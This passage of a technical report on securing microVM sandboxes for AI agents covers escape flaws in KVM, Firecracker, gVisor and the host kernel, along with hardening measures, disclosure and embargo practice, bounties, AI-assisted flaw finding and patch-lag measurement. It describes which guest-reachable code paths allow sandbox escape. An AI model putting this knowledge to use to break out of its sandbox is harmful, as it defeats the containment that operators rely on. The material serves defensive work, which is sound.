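libkrun's count of zero CVEs could mean that the code has no flaws, that nobody has searched for them, or that the developers fixed some without requesting a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think the second is the most likely. libkrun has no public fuzzer, and they found no academic study of its security. It has about 72,000 lines of code, compared with Firecracker's 85,000, but only 2,100 GitHub stars, compared with Firecracker's 34,200. They therefore leave libkrun out of their ranking by CVEs and call its remaining flaws unmeasured.

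Cloud Hypervisor's record shows how quickly the count of known flaws can change once somebody looks for them. Its developers maintain 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the disk device, but their automated checks compile these programs without ever running them. In 2026 a researcher from the Qubes OS security team found the disk flaw by auditing the code by hand. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that running the disk fuzzer might have found it first.

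gVisor and the Linux kernel are the only two projects in the comparison with continuous fuzzing that outsiders can follow on a public dashboard. Firecracker has no public fuzzer, only a build option that makes its behaviour repeatable for anyone who wants to write one. Amazon probably fuzzes it internally, but customers cannot check how thoroughly. No microVM engine in the set combines a hardware boundary with continuous public fuzzing, so an operator has to give up one or the other.

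Fuzzing also has limits. Years of public fuzzing of the Linux kernel did not find Januscape before Kim did. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the discovery of the five recent CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and saw no sign of a fuzzer in any of them. That is weak evidence against fuzzing, though, because gVisor's developers often fix flaws long before anyone assigns a CVE, and flaws that a fuzzer catches early may never get one.

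### When a host kernel flaw is enough by itself

According to the study, a flaw in the host kernel leads to an escape from a microVM only if the VMM also has a flaw, which would make host kernel updates much less urgent for microVM operators. The claim holds for flaws that a program triggers with a system call. Inside a microVM, those calls go to the guest's kernel, so the attacker must first take over the VMM and make the calls from there.

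Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw of this type. It is in the kernel's cryptography interface and lets an ordinary program change the in-memory copy of any file it can read, and so become root. Writing for E2B, Srnka (2026) correctly argued in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that an attacker who used Copy Fail inside a sandbox would still need a separate escape from Firecracker.

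The claim fails for host kernel code that handles a guest's input directly. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, described an escape through KVM's code for AMD processors that needed no flaw in QEMU or any other ordinary program on the host. Januscape doesn't depend on the VMM either. Kim attributes it to "guest-side actions alone" in a summary quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). A researcher used PwnEscape to escape a Firecracker microVM through the host's network code. Januscape and PwnEscape became public after Andronchik and Lokhmakov had finished, but Wilhelm's article was already five years old.

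A host kernel flaw therefore matters mainly if a guest's actions can reach the faulty code. Those actions always reach KVM, nearly always reach the network code, and reach vhost if it is on. They reach the host's cryptography interface only if the VMM or another host program uses it for the guest. Firecracker's total of two CVEs understates the number of ways out of a Firecracker guest, because Januscape and PwnEscape are counted as kernel flaws. gVisor does not use KVM in its default mode, so an operator who runs only gVisor in that mode can take most KVM flaws off the inventory.

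### Nested virtualisation

Like Januscape, Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) is a reason to keep nested virtualisation off. The security company GajShield describes it as another flaw in the shadow MMU that a guest can reach only when nested virtualisation is on. The public demonstration creates a file owned by root on the host, which goes further than Kim's published crash.

Some products turn nested virtualisation on by default. In arrakis, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a program inside the sandbox could open /dev/kvm without extra privileges, and three read-only queries showed that KVM was working. They did not try to create a virtual machine. An operator should check the setting on the host, because even if /dev/kvm is missing inside the guest, an attacker with root there may be able to load a kernel module that provides it.

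Turning off nested virtualisation does not affect agents that only write and run programs, but it stops agents from using Android emulators that need KVM or testing virtualisation software. iximiuz Labs, a site that teaches Linux and containers on practice machines, turned it off after a series of flaws in KVM and the kernel. As a result, its course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is offline until the site can safely restore the feature.

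An operator who decides early whether to turn off nested virtualisation also avoids an emergency change. Cozystack, an open-source platform for building private clouds, runs on Talos Linux, a small distribution for Kubernetes hosts. When Januscape became public, Cozystack users could only turn nested virtualisation off on the kernel's command line, which takes effect at the next boot. In *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026), Cozystack later told them to undo that change and upgrade the kernel instead, since the new kernel removes the flaw whether or not nested virtualisation is on. That advice suits users who need nested virtualisation, but a sandbox operator who doesn't need it has no reason to turn it back on, because a fix for one flaw in the shadow MMU doesn't fix the others.

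### Devices and guest kernels

A VMM's choice of devices can prevent guests from reaching some of KVM's own code. ITScape, the Arm flaw, is in KVM's emulation of a part of the interrupt controller called the ITS. Zaidi (2026), of the Linux support company CIQ, explains that the attack requires a guest with access to an emulated ITS. Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, points out that Firecracker up to version 1.12.1 does not give its guests one, so they could not reach the faulty code in the host's kernel. This statement does not cover newer versions of Firecracker, so their operators need to check whether guests have an emulated ITS.

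Trimming helps most with QEMU, which can attach dozens of devices. But nearly every guest needs a disk and a network card, and Cloud Hypervisor's 2026 escape flaw was in the disk device in its default configuration. For the devices that remain, the operator depends on updates and on how tightly the host confines the VMM.

Even a serial port can let a guest exhaust the host's resources. According to Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations*, the guest's serial port is connected to the VMM's standard output, the stream where a program normally prints its messages. If the host saves that stream without a limit, a guest can print until it fills the host's disk. An early Firecracker CVE involved a similar problem, a serial buffer that grew without limit. Capping or discarding the output keeps it from filling the disk, but the operator loses messages that help explain why a guest crashed.

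Operators can also trim the guest's kernel. Srnka writes that E2B builds its own guest kernels and leaves out features that agents don't need, including the one with the Copy Fail flaw. Trimming makes it harder for an unprivileged program to gain the root access in the guest that Januscape requires. It does little to protect the host when the agent already has root, because the agent can then load other code into the guest's kernel or send requests straight to the devices. The operator also has to build, test and update the kernel, and a program occasionally fails because a feature is missing.

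### The jailer and system call filters

Firecracker applies its system call filter by default, but operators must start it through the jailer to get the rest of the confinement. Firecracker's guidance strongly recommends using the jailer in production and calls for a dedicated, unprivileged user and group for the VMM.

Products do not always follow this advice. On the test server, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the VMM processes of E2B, arrakis and microsandbox all ran as the host's root user with every privilege. An attacker who took over E2B's Firecracker process could make only the 55 permitted calls, but as root. In microsandbox, no filter would limit the attacker's calls. These results are for the self-hosted versions and may not apply to E2B's hosted service.

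An unprivileged account is a weaker barrier if the host kernel is out of date. The Hacker News reports that Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that Kim disclosed in May 2026, reliably gives a local user root on most major distributions. An attacker who has taken over the VMM would have that local access. The filter may still block the calls that the exploit needs, so the account and the filter work best together.

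An operator has to check every thread of the process for a filter. In arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor's main thread has no filter, but the other 32 threads do, including those that handle the guest's devices. Andronchik and Lokhmakov misjudged the product in earlier tests, when they checked only the main thread.

The jailer's main drawback is that the operator must first create accounts and place each guest's disk and kernel files inside its confined directory. A system call filter can also stop the VMM if a new version or custom build makes a call that is not on the filter's list, so the operator needs to test each upgrade with the filter on.

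Some products prevent the operator from adding protection. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's normal system call filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined seven hardening measures and found that an operator cannot add five of them to Daytona without changing its source code. They concluded from the source code of the microVM products that operators can add the missing measures there through configuration, but they did not check that the VMMs still worked with those measures in place. For instance, mapping the VMM's root user to an unprivileged one might remove its access to KVM.

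### Processor protections

Linux turns on most of its protections against Spectre and similar attacks by default, but some administrators switch them off for speed. They should stay on for any host that runs untrusted code, even if that code runs in microVMs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a 2023 study by Weissman and colleagues in which one attack leaked data between Firecracker guests, although it did not work on the same hardware without virtual machines.

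Simultaneous multithreading lets two threads share one processor core. Two guests on the same core share caches and other internal parts, which makes side-channel attacks easier. The Firecracker guidance strongly recommends turning the feature off on hosts that serve several customers. The operator does this with a kernel option at boot and can confirm it in a status file under /sys. Turning it off halves the number of threads the host can run at once, though the loss of speed is usually smaller and depends on the workload. An operator whose guests all belong to the same organisation may reasonably leave it on, provided no sandbox holds secrets that the others must not learn.

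### The host's operating system

The choice of Linux distribution determines how soon an operator gets a kernel fix. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every version of Talos Linux still had a vulnerable kernel when Januscape became public, two days after kernel developers had released the fix. Talos updates the whole system as one image, which keeps hosts identical, but its users must wait for a new image to get a new kernel. A general distribution lets an operator install a kernel from another source in an emergency, but the hosts may then no longer be identical.

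Support for a distribution doesn't guarantee a fix for every package. In November 2025 runc's developers fixed three escape flaws. Ubuntu 24.04's maintainers didn't add the fixes to its standard runc package because they considered the changes too intrusive, but Docker's own package included them. An operator therefore has to know which source supplies each component on the inventory.

Quick updates also have drawbacks, because new kernels sometimes break things and installing one usually requires a reboot. Firecracker's developers test each release on a fixed list of platforms, which may not include the newest kernel. According to the Firecracker documentation, new versions normally appear every two or three months, but older versions can also receive security fixes. The fix for CVE-2026-5747 came out on 7 April 2026 in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. The example host in the inventory runs 1.14.1,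 so it needs an upgrade.

### MicroVMs inside rented virtual machines

Some operators cannot turn off nested virtualisation everywhere because their cluster depends on it. A microVM needs KVM, which works inside a rented virtual machine only if the cloud provider has enabled nested virtualisation for that machine. The alternative is to rent a whole physical server, which the documentation for FirecrackerSharp, a programming library for controlling Firecracker, describes as fairly expensive.

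Running microVMs inside a rented virtual machine involves three kernels: the provider's, the rented machine's and the sandbox's. The operator can still turn off nested virtualisation in the rented machine's KVM, because the microVMs rely on the provider's setting instead. The operator also has to patch the rented machine's kernel like any other host kernel.

According to Ubuntu, the Januscape fix has to go into the provider's kernel. A customer usually cannot see which version of that kernel is running. An operator can ask whether the provider has fixed a particular CVE, how it announces fixes, and whether it offers hardware that no other customer shares. Unshared hardware keeps out other customers who could attack the host, but the provider still does the patching.

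One advantage of this arrangement is that an agent that escapes from its microVM reaches only the rented machine and would still have to break through the provider's boundary. If it gains root on the rented machine, however, it has what an attack like Januscape needs against the provider's host. The operator's microVM therefore also helps protect the provider's other customers.

The operator also depends on the provider to keep nested virtualisation available. If a provider turned it off in an emergency, as iximiuz Labs did on its own machines, no microVM could start. gVisor works without KVM and could serve as a fallback, but only if the operator has already tested the agents' software on it.

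Vercel avoids the problem by running its sandboxes on whole physical servers rented from Amazon's EC2 service. An operator that does the same controls the host kernel and can turn nested virtualisation off. But it pays for whole servers even when they are partly idle, and it has to install every kernel update and schedule every reboot itself.

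## How flaws in this software are found and made public

Operators may learn of a flaw from an advisory that names a corrected version, from an unexplained change in a project's source code, or from an outsider's working exploit. These routes give attackers and operators different amounts of warning, and the developers of KVM, Firecracker and gVisor do not all use the same one.

### Advisories that arrive with the fix

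In a coordinated release, the embargo lasts until the advisory and the fixed version can come out together. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared the two dates for every past CVE in three engines. The advisory and the fix came out on the same day for 15 of runc's 16 CVEs, all five of Firecracker's and all three of Cloud Hypervisor's. For the other runc CVE, the gap was 26 days. It was an old flaw that had come back, and public material already described it.

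The usual measure of speed is the number of days from disclosure to fix. These projects nearly always score zero on it because they publish a flaw and its fix together, so a team that needed three days to fix a flaw would score the same as one that needed three months.

Some vendors' timelines show how long a flaw was known privately before it was published. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (ZDI-26-495, 2026) describes a flaw in ESXi's virtual network card that lets an attacker with high privileges in a guest run code in the hypervisor. Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' findings to vendors, reported the flaw on 2 June 2026 and published it on 29 July, together with the vendor's update. Counted from publication, the patch time is zero days,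 but VMware's customers ran the flawed code for 57 days after the vendor knew about it.

During those weeks, anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it, but most attackers learned of it no earlier than customers did. On the day of release, operators learn which versions are affected and which are fixed, and often get a workaround. The release also gives attackers a description of the flaw and lets them compare the old code with the new. If a cluster needs two weeks to reboot all its hosts, attackers have those two weeks to exploit the hosts that haven't been rebooted.

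### Fixes that come out before the CVE

gVisor's developers tend to put a fix into an ordinary release and leave the CVE for later. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced four recent flaws from the release to the CVE:

| Flaw | Release with the fix | Days from that release to the CVE |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10026 | 30 October 2023 | 458 |
| CVE-2024-10603 | 12 November 2023 | 445 |
| CVE-2023-7258 | 2 December 2023 | 165 |
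| CVE-2025-2713 | 23 March 2024 | 370 |

Operators who installed each gVisor release as it came out had these fixes at least five months before the CVEs were published. Those who upgraded only in response to CVEs ran the flawed code in the meantime, and a scanner that looks for known CVEs would not have flagged it. During those months, attackers could read the changes in gVisor's public source code, although no announcement pointed to them.

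The first two flaws in the table both came from random numbers that an outsider could predict. In April 2026 the developers extended the fix for this weakness to five more places in the code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore advise operators to watch for further CVEs of this kind, but the current release already includes that change.

The Linux kernel project issues its own CVEs, and only after a fix is public. The full set of CVEs for a given month can take a long time to appear. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the kernel CVEs for May 2025 in NVD twice, six weeks apart, and the number rose from 28 to 86. An operator who installs a kernel update only when it has an important CVE is therefore working from an incomplete list. Fixes commonly come first in other software too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study of 312 flaws in Java software by Heng and colleagues, who found that the fix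 came first in about 86% of cases but warn against applying the figure elsewhere.

### When a fix gives the flaw away

Dirty Frag, a pair of Linux kernel flaws that give a local user root access, became public because of a patch. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws to the kernel maintainers on 30 April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026). The maintainers merged a patch for one of the flaws on 5 May. Another researcher recognised the flaw from the patch and published the details with an exploit.

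That ended the embargo, so Kim published the rest. At that point the flaw had no CVE, distributions had no packages ready, and the available exploit gave root with a single command. The other researcher had not known about the embargo. The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) quotes the researcher describing the work as "standard practice once a security-relevant fix lands in a public tree". It is hard to call this a breach, since the researcher had never agreed to the embargo. The maintainers had kept the report private, but the patch had to be public because the kernel is developed in public.

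The fix for Januscape was also public 17 days before Kim's findings came out. In that time, anyone who understood the change could have tried to exploit the flaw, while almost no operator knew why the fix mattered. No evidence has emerged that anyone exploited it during that period.

Flaws are sometimes made public by mistake. In October 2026 Zero Day Initiative sent several kernel reports to the public kernel mailing list, apparently by accident, instead of the private security list. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* describes six flaws, two with severity scores of 9.0. None of the six had a fix in the main kernel, though patches for some were already in testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, also counts six exposed flaws, probably the same ones, and reports a working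 root exploit for one that had no merged fix. One of the six flaws Phoronix describes is in the kernel's network code, which a sandbox operator would want to know about.

Someone else had reported that network flaw to the kernel developers a week earlier. Similarly, in May the security teams Zellic and V12 reported a kernel flaw called DirtyDecrypt and learned that the maintainers had already patched it. An embargo among one group cannot keep a flaw from others who find it independently within weeks.

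### Who hears before everyone else

Early notice matters especially to operators of virtual machine hosts, because a kernel fix normally needs a reboot, and even a few days' warning would be enough to schedule the reboot and move guests. But few sandbox operators can get on the lists that provide it.

The rules in 2025 differed by project, roughly as follows. The kernel's security team handled reports about KVM and the host's network code privately and did not warn operators. Linux distributions could prepare their packages through linux-distros, a private mailing list that allowed embargoes of up to 14 days and admitted only maintainers of an operating system with users outside their own organisation. QEMU's developers also took private reports and involved the distributions in serious cases. Xen, a hypervisor that some clouds use instead of KVM, had the widest early-warning list, open to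 public hosting companies, very large users, vendors and distributors. Firecracker's maintainers could give early warning to a small number of outside users, chosen by the scale of their production use.

Under those rules, a company that rented out Firecracker sandboxes on a large scale might have got early notice of a Firecracker flaw, but it would not have got early notice of a KVM flaw unless it also published a Linux distribution. An organisation that ran agents only for itself would normally not have qualified for early notice of either. Projects can change these rules at any time, so operators should read the current versions before relying on them.

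Companies also give each other early notice through private arrangements. People often label these messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (only the named recipients may know) to clear (anyone may). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explained on 30 October that the labels have no legal force and work only because the recipients agree to follow them.

The case for early notice is that customers get protection the moment a flaw becomes public. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how Space Rogue's employer, the security company Semgrep, learned of a serious flaw about a day in advance and used the time to add detection rules and write notices to customers. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Semgrep benefits from early notice,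 but customers who could not yet patch had the same complaint about the early publication. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, made a similar argument after PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP, leaked in October. According to Akamai's account in Hackaday, attackers began trying to exploit that flaw before most administrators knew there was anything to patch.

Critics object that early notice favours those who receive it. Akamai defends embargoes but cites Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, as an example of this problem. A few companies heard early and advertised that their services were already safe, while Linux distributions had no fix ready. Long embargoes with many participants also tend to leak. The one for Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws published in 2018, was meant to last about six months and ended six days early.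 Space Rogue concedes that vendors sometimes "drag their feet".

For sandbox operators, much of the disagreement over early disclosure is about whether they could use the information to protect themselves before a patch exists. Anyone who had heard about Januscape in June could have been safe without a patch by turning off nested virtualisation, so secrecy left some operators exposed for no benefit to them. But few operators can write their own filter for a flaw in code that every guest's packets pass through, so publishing that kind of flaw before a fix mostly helps attackers. The duplicate reports of 2026 also suggest that it is now fairly likely that someone else has already found a flaw, which favours short embargoes.

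### PwnEscape as a disclosure case

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) went through a private report, a public announcement without details, and a public patch before most operators had a fix to install. The process began with a Vercel challenge, open from 18 August to 1 September 2026, that offered up to $1 million in total for breaking out of the company's sandbox. Vercel based each reward on the greatest impact the researcher could demonstrate and did not pay for findings that came only from reading code. Escapes from the container to the microVM around it did not count, because Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary.

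Paulos Yibelo and his colleagues at pwn.ai, a security company, had studied KVM's shadow MMU for Google's reward programme before turning to the rest of the host. As Yibelo explains in *PwnEscape*, they searched for host code that acts on data from a guest and keeps trusting it after an early check. They found a flaw in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code that lets a guest read the host's memory, and later extended the attack to a full escape. According to Clubic, Vercel confirmed that the researchers had leaked host memory on its production systems, but they took full control of a host only on their own laboratory machines.

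Vercel paid the maximum of $50,000 for the report, the only one in the challenge that it rated critical. The challenge closed on 1 September and the kernel developers accepted a fix on 8 October, so at least five weeks passed between the report and the fix. Clubic attributes the delay to weeks of work and discussion with the kernel's maintainers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What an outsider could learn from it |
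|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Vercel opens its challenge | Nothing about the flaw |
| Early October | Vercel's chief executive announces a "KVM zero day" | A guest can reach its host, and nobody outside has a fix |
| 8 October | Network developers accept the patch | Which code is wrong, and how the patch corrects it |
| 14 October | The patch reaches the main kernel | The same, now in the tree that everyone follows |
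| 15 October | AWS publishes a bulletin | Which kernel versions are affected |
| End of October | Ubuntu and SUSE are still preparing fixes | Most of the technical explanation |

A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before a fix exists. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reported the announcement of one before it had a CVE and before anyone had published the affected versions or an exploit. Cybernews thought the missing detail probably limited the immediate risk. But the announcement was also of little use to operators, and partly misleading, because the flaw is not in KVM. Turning off nested virtualisation, the right response to Januscape, would not have protected them.

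The announcement may have further helped people looking for the flaw. Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, told Cybernews that he rediscovered it in less than two hours after seeing a screenshot of Vercel's award. He says his AI assistant needed only a one-word hint. This is one person's claim, and he may have searched after public discussion of the patch had begun. Yibelo says finding the flaw became much easier once the discussion reached public mailing lists.

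According to iTnews, AWS stated that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that customers of those services did not need to act. This statement does not cover companies that rent whole servers from EC2 and run their own kernels there, as Vercel does. These companies had to patch their host kernels and reboot. By the end of October, Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed kernels, and Red Hat had fixed some of its products. Some hosting companies used temporary measures in the meantime.

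Kernel developers cited in Gerke's German news article *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* date the flaw to 2008. The example host in the inventory still runs kernel 6.12.95, and the fix for that series is in 6.12.113. Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible for the fix, describes it as an extra safeguard and plans a fuller check of the data that guests attach to their packets. Operators should therefore expect another related update, possibly without its own CVE.

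Some sandbox operators got early notice because, according to Yibelo, Vercel identified other affected hypervisor and sandbox providers and warned them. Operators that Vercel did not think of had to learn about the flaw from a social media post, a patch or a bulletin. These informal warnings worked well for the operators who received them, but they depended entirely on one company's judgement and contacts.

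### What finders are paid

Bounties influence which software researchers examine and whether they report what they find. Cybernews reports that Google's kvmCTF programme paid Kim $250,000 for Januscape, five times what Vercel paid for PwnEscape. Yet both flaws let a guest take over its host, and PwnEscape's conditions are less demanding because it does not need nested virtualisation.

Several security experts criticised Vercel's award as too small. One engineer claimed the flaw would have sold for $1 million on the underground market, but gave no evidence. Vercel had announced its maximum award in advance, and was paying for a flaw in software that it did not write and that its competitors also use. Its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, agreed that the reward was too small for such a widespread flaw. He suggested a shared fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

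Yibelo liked the idea and warned that many capable researchers no longer report what they find. If he is right, some flaws in widely used components never reach a maintainer through any of the routes described here. A shared fund would help because a single company has little reason to pay researchers what a flaw is worth when most of the benefit goes to others. Contributors would have to agree on how to divide the cost, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

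Vercel pays researchers only after a live demonstration of an attack. This keeps out weak reports, but it also leads researchers to build working exploits earlier than they otherwise would, and some of those could leak.

### How AI changes the pace

AI laboratories have started to report flaws in virtualisation software. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with reporting the Firecracker flaw that AWS fixed in April 2026. An AI model may have found the flaw, but AWS does not explain how it was discovered.

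Yibelo says the PwnEscape team found the initial flaw within three days of taking up the challenge. People chose the questions and directed the work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning about source code. The model ran inside the team's own research software, which kept track of failed ideas and ran several investigations at once. iTnews reports that pwn.ai put the cost of using the model at under $700.

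That figure excludes the researchers' pay, the cost of building their software and any failed attempts on other code. The team also had previous experience with KVM, so a beginner could not expect to find an escape for that price. The three days cover only finding the initial flaw, not producing the full escape. The claim still matters because a small team found a serious flaw in code that had been public for 18 years.

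AI may make an even bigger difference after a fix is public. Finding a new flaw means searching code that may contain none, whereas a public patch shows an attacker the faulty lines, leaving them to work out only why the lines were wrong and how to reach them. Hiding a security fix among the many ordinary changes kernel developers publish used to give some protection, because few people had the time and skill to read them all. A model can read every change at low cost and pick out the ones that look like security fixes.

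InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues. He thinks embargoes therefore protect less than they did, and that open-source projects need to fix flaws and release updates faster. Hackaday estimates that AI has cut the time needed to turn a flaw's published details into a working exploit to hours.

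Neither account measures how often this succeeds, and Ka's two hours could be an unusually easy case. The researcher who ended the Dirty Frag embargo described reading the patch and did not credit a model, so a person can do this too. But an attacker who can try every kernel change needs to succeed only occasionally. When a CVE came out weeks after the fix, few people used to have understood the change by then. Now attackers may already know how to use the flaw by the time the CVE warns operators about it.

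Embargoes around other software have failed in the same period. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) of 20 November reports that the research firm Calif published its account of Java4Shell, a flaw in Java, ahead of schedule because the details had leaked. The developers released fixes that afternoon. PHP2Shell, also from Calif, leaked early too. Neither is a virtualisation flaw, but both would affect the images and services of many sandbox clusters. A leak may force a project to publish a fix at short notice for both itself and operators.

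Operators can also use a model to read patches quickly, comparing each new kernel release with the inventory and flagging changes to KVM, vhost, the tap device or packet handling. If a flagged change turns out to be harmless, the operator has only rebooted earlier than it otherwise would have.

### Which feeds to watch

No single vulnerability feed covers all the software on a host. OSV, an open database that many automated scanners use, returned nothing when Andronchik and Lokhmakov searched it for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, libkrun and gVisor. It worked well only for runc, where it even listed an advisory that had no CVE. A scanner that depends on OSV may therefore report no known flaws on a Firecracker host that lacks an important fix.

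| Component | Earliest reliable sign of a fix | Where the CVE or advisory appears |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, including KVM, vhost and network code | Stable kernel releases | The kernel's linux-cve-announce mailing list, then the distribution's security notices |
| Firecracker and its jailer | The project's releases | Its GitHub security advisories and AWS's bulletins |
| Cloud Hypervisor | The project's releases | Its GitHub security advisories |
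| gVisor | The project's releases | NVD, often months later |
| runc | The project's releases | OSV and its GitHub security advisories |
| libkrun | The project's releases | None published by May 2026 |

The operator also needs security notices from the distribution or vendor that supplies each component. Operators who rent virtual machines need their provider's notices for the kernel beneath those machines. Openwall's public security mailing list is a useful supplement, since finders and maintainers announce flaws in many open-source projects there.

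Filtering these feeds by severity score can hide important entries. GitHub scored one Cloud Hypervisor flaw, CVE-2026-27211, at 7.2 in its own advisory and 9.1 in the public CVE register. The two scores differed on whether an attacker needs local access. An alert set to fire only for critical flaws would have fired for the register entry but not for the advisory. Similarly, the kernel's CVE team scored PwnEscape at 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it at 8.8.

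Filtering by the components on the inventory is safer. It leaves more entries to read, but operators can quickly dismiss the many kernel CVEs for code that the host never loads. CVEs for gVisor and the kernel regularly come after the fix, so operators should treat each new release of either as a possible security update, even if nobody has called it one.

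## Measuring the delay between a fix and a protected host

Patch lag is the time between when a fix is released and when a host is protected. It can last weeks even if the operator reads every release note on the day it appears. It consists of up to five delays, and an operator who records only the total cannot tell which one to shorten.

| Wait | Begins when | Ends when | Where to find the dates |
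|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix | The flaw or a correction for it first becomes public | The project releases a fixed version in the series that the host uses | The project's source history and release notes |
| Distribution package | That release comes out | A fixed package reaches the archive that the host installs from | The distribution's security notices and tracker |
| Product pin | A fixed version of the engine is available | The sandbox product moves to it | The product's source code or installation script |
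| Installation | The fixed package or product version is available | The corrected file is on the host's disk | The package manager's log |
| Restart | The corrected file is on the disk | The host runs the corrected code | The running kernel's version and the start time of each VMM process |

Few components go through all five. An ordinary Ubuntu kernel has no product pin, and a sandbox product that downloads Firecracker directly has no distribution package to wait for.

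A flaw and its fix often become public on different days, so the operator should record both dates. The operator should measure the delay from the earlier date, because an attacker could have begun work then. Measuring from the later date shows how long the hosts were exposed to attackers who don't read source code changes.

The wait for a restart is the easiest to measure incorrectly. Most inventory tools list installed packages, so a host that has the new kernel on disk but hasn't rebooted looks patched. On Debian, the usual command for the running kernel's version (`uname -r`) shows only a compatibility label, according to the Linux administration site TecAdmin. The `uname -v` command shows the exact package version. A live patch corrects the running code without changing what either command shows, so operators need to record live patches separately.

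For a VMM, the operator has to check every running process. The jailer copies the Firecracker program into each guest's directory, so replacing the original file doesn't change the copies. Linux exposes the program behind each process as /proc/PID/exe, so the operator can compare that file's checksum with the new release's to find guests still running old code.

One host can have very different patch lags for different flaws. On 1 November, the example host in the inventory had the Januscape fix but was 24 days behind on PwnEscape, counted from the day kernel developers accepted the patch. It was 208 days behind on CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker flaw fixed on 7 April. A single patch lag figure for the host would hide the Firecracker problem.

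### Januscape from merge to package

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the fix became public |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Maintainers merge the fix into the main kernel | 0 |
| 4 July | Fixed releases come out for seven stable series | 15 |
| 6 July | Kim's findings become public | 17 |
| 11 July | Fixed packages are still pending for every supported Ubuntu release | 22 |

On 11 July, an Ubuntu host that relied on the distribution's kernel lagged the fix by at least 22 days and Kim's publication by at least five. Fifteen of those 22 days were upstream, because kernel developers merge a fix into the development version first and copy it into the stable series later. An operator who installs only stable releases cannot shorten that part of the delay.

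The Czech Linux news site Root.cz lists the first release in each kernel series with the Januscape fix: 5.10.260, 5.15.211, 6.1.177, 6.6.144, 6.12.95, 6.18.38 and 7.1.3. An operator can compare these with the versions in a distribution's archive. Debian's *CVE-2026-64526*, a tracker page for a different kernel flaw, lists the packages available at one point in the summer. Debian 12's security archive had 6.1.177-1, which includes the Januscape fix. Debian 11's had 5.10.259-1, which is one release too early to include it unless Debian had backported the fix.

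The delay also depends on which archive a host uses. Debian publishes urgent updates in a separate security archive and moves them into the main one at intervals. After 17 November, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-64317*, Debian 12's main archive still held kernel 6.1.176-1, while the security archive had reached 6.1.192-3. A host configured without the security archive would therefore have had a kernel from before the Januscape fix more than four months after the flaw became public, and its package manager would have reported that everything was up to date.

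CVE-2026-46113, the related flaw in the shadow MMU, had its own fix in May. A host with only one of the two fixes was still vulnerable to the other flaw, so Cozystack's instructions for Talos Linux covered both. The delay for such a pair ends on the day the host runs both fixes. A distribution that copies individual fixes into an older kernel can deliver one without the other, so an operator has to look up each CVE separately.

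### Eight days after the CVE-2026-99312 fix

CVE-2026-99312 affects AMD hosts with nested virtualisation switched on. KVM kept using a page table after freeing it, so root in a guest could read and write the host's memory. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the flaw and reported it to the cloud provider DigitalOcean. In a test at DigitalOcean, according to TecAdmin, the researchers read about 127 GB of a host's memory and made a controlled 32-byte write.

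The fixed stable kernels came out on 17 November 2026. TecAdmin checked the distributions on 25 November for this flaw and for NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288), which lets anyone who can reach an open TCP port crash the machine.

| Distribution | CVE-2026-99312 | NoisyTCP |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Debian 12 | No fix yet | Fixed |
| Ubuntu 22.04 to 26.10 | Fix in preparation | Fix in preparation |
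| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | Affected, according to reports | No fixed kernel |

Debian 12 users had one fix but not the other, so a distribution's usual speed doesn't show whether it has fixed a particular flaw. The cause was probably upstream, because TecAdmin lists fixed releases only for the 7.3, 6.18 and 6.12 kernel series, while Debian 12 normally uses 6.1 and Ubuntu 22.04 uses 5.15. Their maintainers apparently had no fixed release to build from and would have had to adapt the fix themselves. Debian 12 also offers a 6.12 kernel, but TecAdmin lists its package as 6.12.117, one release before the fix.

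Debian's tracker supports part of this account. It lists 6.12.118-1, the first fixed version, in Debian 13's security archive. The claims about Debian 12 and Ubuntu rely on TecAdmin's article. Version numbers cannot confirm them, because the "-3" in Debian's 6.1.192-3 marks a later Debian revision, which may or may not include the missing fix. Confirming them requires the distribution's entry for the specific CVE.

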